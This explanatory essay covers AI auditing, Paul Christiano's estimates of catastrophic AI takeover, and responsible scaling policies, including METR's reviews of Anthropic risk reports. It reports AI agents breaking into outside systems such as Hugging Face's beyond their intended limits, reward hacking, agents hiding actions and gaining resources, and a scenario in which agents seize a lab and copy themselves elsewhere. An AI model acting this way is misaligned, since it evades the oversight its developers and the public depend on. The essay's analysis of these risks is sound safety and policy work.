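The amount of material is another problem. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, some of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR gave much of the reading to AI agents that it called "often unreliable". METR used about $400,000 of computing credits on the analysis. That is as much as the AVERI paper budgets for an entire AAL-1 audit, so the paper's cost estimates may already be too low, although investigating an incident is a different job from a routine audit.

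Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should state what they haven't tested, and that a conclusion should lapse when the system changes. They also want auditors to look for deliberate underperformance from AAL-2 upwards. These are sensible rules for being honest about weak methods, but they don't make the methods stronger. Specialists are also scarce, and they estimate that organisations assessing frontier AI have only a few hundred.

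### Depending on the company

Companies decide whether to admit auditors and what those auditors can use. During its investigation, METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on how much text its AI tools could process per minute, and the limit eventually rose tenfold.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a desk and an invitation to staff drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Ngo admitted that fear of antagonizing executives governed many of his actions at OpenAI, which suggests that this pressure is real. Chiodo also objects that Anthropic would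 keep the right to redact sensitive information, though Amodei says it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023, draws the opposite lesson from experience. He thinks the government's mistake was not having evaluators inside the labs. The AVERI paper also supports embedded auditors, citing the inspection of large banks and nuclear plants as precedents. Banks can't legally remove those inspectors, but an AI company that voluntarily invites auditors in can later ask them to leave. Embedding auditors therefore looks worthwhile for the access it gives them, but they need a legal right of entry for that access to be dependable.

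### Credibility that a company hasn't earned

A weak audit may be worse than none if people trust it. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both had auditors before they collapsed in accounting scandals. The public also tends to think an audit guarantees there is no fraud, which is far more than auditors promise. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible-AI work at Meta, warns in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe.

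To address this, the paper proposes printing the assurance level on every report and having the oversight body punish bad auditors. It also opposes giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits. But calling AAL-1 an audit weakens the paper's case. The paper concedes that some other industries wouldn't accept such a review as an audit, and a headline saying that a model "passed an audit" is unlikely to mention the level.

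Auditors also need standards to judge a company against. Existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, so auditors have to rely heavily on the company's own promises. These may be in a responsible scaling policy, which commits the company to certain safeguards or to stopping as its models become more dangerous. A company that made only modest promises could get a clean report by keeping them.

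### What companies and governments have adopted

AVERI's clearest direct contribution is to the rules evaluators set for themselves. In December 2025 it founded the AI Evaluator Forum with METR, Transluce, RAND and four other organisations. The forum recommends baseline terms for evaluators' contracts, and its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

AVERI's influence on what the labs have done is harder to establish. METR had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, and the AVERI paper counts this among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI's pilot of on-site assessments in November 2026 has several features the paper recommends, and people from three of the four organisations involved co-wrote the paper. AVERI may therefore have had some influence, but those organisations were doing similar work before it launched. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google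 DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The AVERI paper also cites FINRA as a precedent, but FINRA is an obvious model for such a body.

The main laws and codes also came before AVERI's launch. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to undergo independent evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. According to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. It doesn't require companies to hire an outside auditor. According to the AVERI paper, the law fully covers information security, partly covers misuse and unintended behaviour, and omits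 harms such as emotional dependence. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues think California still needs a stronger system of outside evaluation.

The commitment closest to Brundage's aim came from the White House. On 29 September 2026, President Trump previewed a voluntary accord with AI companies, which at first had no deadlines. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that it raised questions about enforcement. On 3 December, the administration announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company will also form an internal safety team by then, adopt minimum standards for its internal controls by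 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board members review its compliance by the same date.

There is no clear evidence that AVERI brought this about. AI systems broke into other companies' computers over the summer, and Amodei then called for embedded evaluators, which would be enough to explain it. The commitment falls well short of the paper's proposal. It is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The published deadlines don't specify what auditors may see, how thorough they must be or whether they will publish anything, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a three-week review of a single model. The pledge's wording also appears to let each company choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that Brundage and his co-authors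 wanted to start replacing by the end of the year.

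## Paul Christiano's estimates of how likely catastrophe is

In September 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year at 4%. That is tens of thousands of times higher than one in a million, Brundage's example of a risk of catastrophe that the public might accept. Christiano has published estimates like this for years, but they cover different events and periods and rest on different assumptions, so any two of them may not be comparable.

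### What he meant by a slow takeoff

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, debated how abruptly AI would change the world (*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). Hanson expected gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution. Ten years later, in *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) took the gradual side and gave a definition that people could check. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

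Even Christiano's slow takeoff includes four years in which the world economy doubles. That requires growth of about 19% a year, about six times the usual 3%, at which doubling takes about 23 years. He also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41% a year). "Slow" describes the final approach to superintelligence. He thought AI would have a larger effect on the world early in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because weaker systems would already be transforming it.

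Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the real thing, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. He claimed that this system would be almost as useful, economically and militarily, as the one that follows. Chimpanzees and humans seem to contradict this, because their brains are similar but their effects on the world are very different. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for that kind of usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily with AI.

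In 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line in an exchange with Christiano that the two later made public. He agreed that every powerful system will have a weaker predecessor, but he saw no reason why a predecessor with 95% of the technology should have even 10% of the impact. He argued that AlphaGo added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Thresholds can also turn a small gain in ability into a large change in behaviour. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it is sure it can hide everything before it acts. Yudkowsky also thought regulation and institutional delay would keep early AI from showing up in economic statistics, and he expected growth to stay near its usual rate until the world abruptly ended.

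In a reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano later raised his probability of a fast takeoff, on his own definition, from 30% to somewhere between 40% and 50%. Most of the increase concerned cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he used a simple model to explain where that boundary lies. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the total first doubles in a single year when AI output grows from one unit to three, taking the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of a unit, so the total rose from about 1.01 units to 2 over those four years. A little growth in human output would make that a full doubling.

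Takeoff is fast if AI output grows much faster than threefold a year. If it rose tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, and total output would have grown by little more than 12% in the previous four years. Christiano thought AI output was then growing faster than threefold a year, but he expected people and AI to be more productive together than apart, which would slow the takeoff. Another participant thought this effect was too small to matter. The two could agree on the facts about AI progress and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow, because the definition depends on the whole economy.

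### Extinction, takeover and other bad futures

In April 2023 Christiano published *My views on "doom"*, a short post for people who kept asking him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. He thought the question mixed up several others. He distinguished everyone dying from humanity having a bad future, since AI systems could take over without killing everyone. He defined an AI takeover as AI systems governing the world without sharing our values or caring much about helping us. He also separated deaths caused by AI itself from deaths soon afterwards caused by other effects of AI-driven technological change, such as a war with new weapons.

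Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. That includes a 15% chance that systems built by people take over, and a 7% chance that those systems don't but build smarter ones that eventually do. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy.

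| Outcome | Most people die | Most people survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| War, terrorism and similar causes | 9% | – | 9% |
| Other irreversible mistakes | – | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

Most people survive in more than half of the bad futures in this breakdown, so quoting the 46% as Christiano's chance of extinction more than doubles it. Even the 20% is his estimate that more than half of humanity dies, which needn't mean extinction. The even split between deaths and survival after a takeover is approximate, because he set a ten-year limit for the deaths but not for the takeover. When readers asked about this, he said that almost all the takeover risk fell within ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. He thought people might survive a takeover mainly because AI systems could care about them a little.

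These estimates assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. In the comments, Christiano said that without such efforts he would put the chance of a takeover by human-built systems at about 50%, rather than 15%. So he thought ordinary precautions would remove most of the risk. He also said he had very little idea how hard the problem would be and little sympathy for people who were confident either way.

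Christiano asked readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

### How soon he expected it in 2023

Later in 2023, in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy. Christiano took this to mean producing about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. He gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel's summary of the episode lists both percentages as Christiano's timelines without naming the event, so readers could easily mistake them for forecasts of AGI.

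AGI would come before the Dyson-sphere stage. Christiano said that to reach that stage by 2030, AI would probably have to be doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview, by 2026 or 2027. He thought this was possible but left little time for delays. AI was improving fast, and it was hard to point to anything that would stop it. But he saw little proof even in principle that AI could do very useful intellectual work, and no trend for predicting when it would.

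Christiano then tried to estimate what a model with 100,000 times the effective training compute of GPT-4 could do. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He gave the model a 50% chance of being as smart as people in all the ways that matter. If it was, he saw a 50% chance that companies would still have to gather data and rearrange work before it could do most jobs. That left a 25% chance of a system that could step into any job right away. He noticed that these guesses would suggest about a 60% chance of reaching the Dyson-sphere stage by 2040, though he had just said 40%. He had no idea which number he would endorse on reflection. The original figures were six to nine months old, and he called all of them "pretty made up".

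### The estimate of September 2026

When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he wrote that rapid progress in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In 2023 he had also given 15% for a similar event, a takeover by human-built AI, but that estimate covered a takeover at any time.

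Part of his reason was that AI may soon automate AI research and start an intelligence explosion, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next. This loop could still die out, because ideas may get harder to find and researchers need chips to test them, which extra software researchers can't supply. Christiano considers the evidence very uncertain, but thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months of full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years or so since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes that much progress would produce superintelligence.

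OpenAI had predicted that it might have the capabilities needed for full automation within 18 months. Christiano's own range for full automation ran from several months to several years, and this uncertainty alone keeps a one-year estimate well below 100%.

Christiano's other reason is that training may give AI agents goals their developers didn't want. Companies train agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for high scores on tasks, but nobody can put everything they want into a score. An agent may instead learn to pursue a goal that went along with high scores in training, such as making a test pass by any means. If it is capable enough to realise that people would stop it, it has a reason to hide its actions and gain resources that make it harder to stop. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on scores. He warns that an AI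 may adopt subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, whatever goal they give it (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

The two reasons make each other worse, because faster research leaves less time to work on alignment while the systems become more dangerous. Christiano expects that if companies build superintelligence without much better alignment, people will permanently lose control of it, and most people could die.

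In his statement, Christiano cited recent incidents as public evidence that the danger from reward-driven training was no longer just theoretical. That summer, AI agents from the labs had broken into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. In *Pick Your Poison*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the host pointed out that the result was more frightening the less careless OpenAI had been. Better engineering could prevent a repeat if ordinary carelessness let OpenAI's model out of its test, but the problem lies deeper if the precautions were reasonable. Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had been careless and that there was also a deeper problem.

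The attack is good evidence that a capable agent can pursue a task far beyond the limits its developers intended. It is weaker evidence for the most worrying part of Christiano's argument, a lasting goal of gaining power over people, because the model was supposed to be hacking something.

Taken literally, the two percentages also imply that the risk rises over time, but they aren't nearly precise enough to show what Christiano expects in any particular year. A constant 4% a year would give a three-year risk of about 11.5% (1 − 0.96³). To reach 15%, the risk in the second and third years has to average about 5.9%, assuming the world gets through the first. A rise like this makes sense if full automation is more likely to come later in the period. But a constant 5.3% a year would also give 15%. That is close to 4%, and Christiano wrote that his numbers didn't come from a model that produces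 precise or stable estimates.

### What he said in November

Christiano sounded more alarmed two months later, on 10 November, when he gave the first of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him calling the previous three to six months "extremely alarming" to people who follow the field closely. He thought events looked roughly as he would expect them to shortly before something very bad happened.

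On 16 November, in a second episode called *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano for the risk of an AI takeover within a year. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down significantly. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

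He gave several other figures that month, and the table sets them beside those from September.

| Occasion (2026) | Event | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | His overall view | 4% |
| Board statement | Same | 3 years | His overall view | 15% |
| Hinton Lectures | Death, enslavement or serious disruption to life from misaligned AI | 1 year | His overall view | "Maybe 20 percent" |
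| Patel interview | AI takeover | 1 year | His overall view | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Patel interview | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, no precautions that slow developers significantly | Well above 10% |
| Patel interview | Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 |

The 20% from the lectures is compatible with the lower figure from the interview, since it includes collateral damage that stops short of a takeover. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes this estimate and another, that building AI as fast as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". Wilkins took the coin flip to be about the next year or so. That is hard to reconcile with the interview, because a takeover that depends on superintelligence can't have a one-in-two chance of happening within a year if superintelligence has only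 a one-in-three chance of arriving by then. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a more plausible reading, in which the odds cover three years and apply if the labs take no proactive steps.

Christiano's interview figures also allow a rough estimate of the chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, and the risk at full speed is well above 10%, that chance must be well above 30%. This fits his view, as Patel summarizes it, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent system.

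Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, rounds the interview answer to a single number, which makes it look as if Christiano more than doubled his September estimate of 4%. He may have, but his answer is also consistent with the old estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for comparing 1% with 10%, the halfway point is about 3.2%, so 4% is slightly nearer to 10% than to 1%. If he did mean 10%, his three-year estimate would have to rise too. It would be about 20% if the risk for the later two years stayed at its September level.

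Another remark from the lectures drew more attention. *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Heart disease and cancer each cause roughly a fifth to a quarter of deaths in North America, so AI would have to account for at least that much of a typical listener's lifetime risk. In 2023 Christiano had put the chance of most people dying because of a takeover at 11%. The remark suggests that he now thinks a deadly takeover is much more likely over the long run, which comparing one-year figures would not show.

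### What changed his mind

Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and to measurements by METR. In 2023 he had doubts, having seen little evidence that AI could do very useful intellectual work, and the mathematical results provide plenty. How far this success carries over to running a research programme is less clear, because nobody can check a research idea as reliably as a proof, and experiments take time and chips. But Christiano's forecast is mostly about automating AI research, and much of that work is programming and mathematics.

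He also worries that slowing down has become harder. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen, so he wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until their security is better. He doubts that the labs' risk assessments would reveal a problem in time. These worries affect his probabilities directly, because in 2023 he thought precautions would lower the risk of takeover from about 50% to 15%, and they can't do that if companies are unable to take them.

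In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes the sort of scenario Christiano has in mind as a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. In this scenario, agents working inside an AI company gain effective control of it and copy themselves elsewhere. Billions of highly capable copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the government. Christiano stressed that the timing was highly uncertain but thought this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months.

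Such a scenario would almost certainly be a fast takeoff by his 2018 definition. For a four-year doubling to finish by November 2027, world output would have to double from its November 2023 level, and it is nowhere near on course to do so. The takeoff could count as slow only if superintelligence then existed for years without causing a one-year doubling. Christiano's old expectation might still prove right, but that now depends on the one-in-three scenario not happening.

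Christiano has changed his mind much less about the mechanism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. That makes the new estimates more credible in one respect, since he didn't invent the theory to fit the summer's incidents. But repeating the theory adds no evidence for it, so the estimates have to rest on the pace of AI progress and on how AI agents behave.

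### How much the numbers can bear

Christiano has no record of past cases to calculate from, so he weighs several uncertain arguments and expresses the result as a percentage. Another expert can weigh the same arguments differently without making an identifiable mistake. A commenter on his 2023 post had arrived at similar numbers, including 24% for takeover, but took the agreement mainly as a sign of how little can be learned from such numbers. People who are very unsure tend to choose figures that are not close to 0% or 100%.

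A year without a takeover wouldn't settle much either. Suppose someone thinks Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be the right risk for the coming year. Christiano's figure implies a 90% chance of no takeover and the sceptic's implies 99.9%, so if the year passes without one, confidence in Christiano's figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%. His forecast of superintelligence is easier to test. Against a sceptic who gives it 1%, a year without superintelligence would reduce confidence in Christiano's forecast from 50% to about 40%, but only if the industry hadn't slowed down.

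Figures such as 22% and 46% look more precise than they are. A reader will assume that 25% or 40% would have been wrong, when Christiano might have given either on another day. Journalists also tend to drop the conditions attached to his estimates, as they did with the coin flip. Some of the press reaction concerned his motives. Wilkins asked why anyone who believed this would sit on OpenAI's board. That is a fair question about his conduct, but the answer wouldn't change the probability of a takeover.

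Still, the numbers are more precise than Christiano's wording. In September he called the risk "meaningful", which could describe anything from one in a thousand to one in two, and the figures in the footnote exclude most of that range. He said they were there to show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and readers can use them that way without trusting the exact values. Even if he had overestimated the one-year risk a hundredfold, it would be 0.04%, which is 400 times Brundage's one in a million.

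That reasoning works for someone who accepts the mechanism but thinks Christiano has exaggerated the odds. It works much less well for someone who thinks language models can't take over AI research, since most of the near-term risk he describes would then disappear.

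## Paul Christiano on scaling policies and when to stop

In his 2023 estimates, Christiano assumed that people would take precautions against a takeover. That year he was promoting one such precaution, the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI developer states in advance how dangerous a model it can handle safely and promises to stop if its models become more dangerous than that. METR, which began as a team at Christiano's research centre, published an early guide to the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which credits him with "much of the intellectual content and design".

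### From a test result to a decision

METR wanted a policy to have five parts. Limits are the test results that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, and protections are the safeguards needed to contain the danger. Evaluations are the procedures for catching early warning signs. The response is a commitment to pause if a model passes a limit and the company can't improve its safeguards quickly. Accountability means the company can't change its commitments hastily or in secret, and outsiders can check whether it keeps them.

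METR used biological weapons as an example. Some biologists worry that a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols that now take years of training to master. A developer could make that ability one of its limits. The developer might test for it by asking people with little biology training to plan laboratory work, half with the model and half with only the internet. If the model hardly helps, the developer carries on and repeats the test with its next model.

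If the model helps a lot, the developer has to check its safeguards against misuse and theft. It must be able to stop users, including its own staff, from getting this help, for instance by monitoring them or training the model to refuse. Otherwise it must not deploy the model, even internally. It must also be able to prevent theft of the weights, because thieves could remove the restrictions. If it can't, it must secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models with this ability until its security is good enough. A developer with both safeguards can keep offering the model, which may also be very useful for medical research.

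METR thought adequate safeguards might be a long way off for some abilities, such as automating AI research, which could quickly lead to even more dangerous systems. In such cases, a policy might require an indefinite pause.

METR also worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A company that had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, could in some cases keep scaling because its rivals were. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

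### Christiano's case in October 2023

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that AI developers had neither the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman AI without considerable risk nor the security to train it safely. He thought that unless safeguards improved, the only question would be when to pause. Pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world, but he considered the risk at the time low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan for noticing and responding to greater danger. In his view, a public policy with specific conditions for stopping would let outsiders judge that plan much better than a vague promise to improve safety later.

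Anthropic had just published a scaling policy that set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one before. Christiano liked that particular test results would move the company to ASL-3, where criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that Anthropic had to define ASL-4 before it scaled past ASL-3. But he thought the tests were very rough, and he was concerned that nobody had worked out the audits outsiders would need to trust the company's security and that its board could approve changes to the policy without independent oversight.

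Christiano thought a very good policy, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, giving developers time to manage the risk or stop. He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. A tenfold cut means removing 90% of the risk, so nearly every step must work. For example, if warnings come in time in 95% of dangerous cases and developers respond adequately to 90% of those warnings, the policies remove 85.5% of the risk, about a sevenfold cut.

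A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post called the tenfold claim "wild", arguing that much of the variation in how AI turns out comes from how difficult alignment is. This is a good objection, because if alignment is easy, a policy has little risk to remove, and if it is extremely hard, better safeguards won't be enough and the outcome depends on whether companies actually stop. Christiano's claim therefore relies heavily on the promise to pause. He recognised this to some extent, since his main concern was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

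Christiano didn't want voluntary policies to replace regulation. Some companies wouldn't adopt them, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would offer on their own. But he expected the policies to make regulation easier by showing lawmakers what was practical and making serious precautions seem normal. He said he wasn't a policy expert, and that he would have significant reservations if he thought the policies made regulation harder.

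Christiano also thought a global pause would reduce risk significantly further if it lasted, was well enforced and stopped production of some computing hardware. It would have major downsides, and he thought governments were unlikely to agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about pausing large training runs only in the West, because chip production would continue, so developers could use the extra hardware to catch up faster afterwards, and some work would move to places with laxer rules. But he thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be requiring safeguards that would slow companies down, or limiting how fast training compute could grow.

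### The charge of legitimising the race

A critic who had objected to Christiano's arguments in private conversations repeated the objections in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critic wrote that Anthropic's policy let the company keep scaling as long as its own staff and trustees didn't consider the risk of a catastrophe too high. The critic thought Anthropic had invented a risk framework while ignoring older and more thorough methods, and that lobbying governments to adopt the framework would help companies avoid accountability. The critic also rejected Christiano's worry about a hardware build-up during a pause, because the research group AI Impacts had found no historical precedent for one.

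Christiano had already answered part of this in his post. He agreed that it was reasonable to object to calling a policy "responsible" if private companies still imposed a 1% risk of extinction, and he worried that the name could create a false sense of security. But he thought published thresholds gave critics something specific to criticize, which could push companies to do better and show lawmakers the need for stricter rules. METR revised its guide within a month because readers feared the guide presented the policies as a good substitute for regulation.

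Financial ties made the criticism harder to dismiss. Holden Karnofsky, another leading advocate of scaling policies, disclosed in *We're not ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That doesn't refute his arguments, but he stood to gain from further scaling while helping to design the rules for it.

Scaling policies helped lead to regulation, as Christiano hoped, but California's 2025 law lets companies design their own risk management, which is close to what his critic feared.

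### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's policy at first worked roughly as its designers intended. In May 2025 the company applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological or similar weapons. It didn't have to pause, because the safeguards were ready. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), including Karnofsky, wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with human misuse. They produced the report as practice for possible future duties covering AI systems that act against their developers, and judged the risk of such actions contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible".

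In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to stop training more capable models until the required safeguards were in place. The company now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It separately lists the safeguards it would like the whole industry to adopt. The new condition is much weaker because a company in a close race can easily conclude that it isn't clearly ahead.

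OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "high" dangerous capabilities, and also during development if the capabilities are "critical". But OpenAI may relax these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is less demanding than METR's escape clause, which would have required the company to admit that its own scaling was unsafe.

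Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI can be built safely but still says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This promise has no threshold or test, and scaling policies were supposed to replace such promises with something outsiders could check.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

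Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed several. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's August report covered models that existed by 15 July, including one the company used only internally. By then Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low.

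In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that rating in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

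If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that reason weakens as models become more capable. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

METR had far more access for a second review, which covered the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. However, it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, an ability that METR had said in 2023 might justify an indefinite pause. Outside experts and the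 company can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's finding doesn't prove that a pause was already due under the original idea, because an early warning comes before the danger itself.

Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The new thresholds may be better, and Christiano himself wanted better tests. But when a company revises a limit just as its models approach it, outsiders need some way to tell whether it has improved the test or avoided the result. For this reason, Christiano asked in 2023 for independent oversight of such changes.

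The reports do disclose problems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) praises the company's disclosures and describes lapses it admitted. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also repeatedly let its training process grade models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Outsiders would probably never have heard of these lapses without the reports, but learning about them afterwards does not ensure that a company will stop in time.

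### The proposal to stop improving algorithms

In November 2026 Christiano went further than any scaling policy. He told Patel that the labs should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. His argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence might arrive within a year if the labs don't slow down.
2. Developers will probably have to slow down at some point on the way, because they are likely to lose control of their systems if they don't.
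3. They can afford to slow down only if an adversary can't steal their models or methods and carry on without them.
4. The labs' current security can't prevent such a theft.

So each improvement made now may also speed up whoever steals it, and leave the labs less room to be careful later. The proposal covers methods for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and for reinforcement learning. Singling out algorithms makes sense because they are easy to copy. A thief needs a warehouse and a power supply to use stolen chips, but a major improvement to a training method may fit in a short document or an engineer's memory. Christiano pointed out that such methods spread "even normally", without theft.

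There is good evidence for the fourth premise, at least at OpenAI. According to Constantin, Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the algorithmic work. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) describes how a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. The evidence about Anthropic is more mixed. Another startup, Cathedral, got into Anthropic's business systems, but Anthropic said the intruders had reached neither its source code nor its model weights. Still, if a small startup can get that far, a government's hackers could presumably get further.

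Christiano's proposal follows the logic of the 2023 policies more closely than it may seem. In METR's example, a developer that couldn't protect a dangerous model had to stop building similar models. Christiano now thinks developers lack that security and the danger may be months away, so he wouldn't wait for a test result. METR's October review gives some support to his doubts about the labs' risk assessments.

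### Six to 12 months

Christiano's estimate that fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12, looks optimistic. His proposal is mostly about theft by governments, and in 2023 he expected security against motivated governments to be "extremely difficult to achieve". AI may have made defence easier since then, but it also helps attackers. A company could stop the simplest break-ins within months, mainly by restricting access and protecting employee accounts. Keeping out a determined intelligence service could take much longer, so the length of the halt depends on which attackers the labs must defend against.

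It also depends on what else has to be ready. Mowshowitz summarises the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are good enough to continue. If alignment is a condition, nobody can promise an end within a year. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development.

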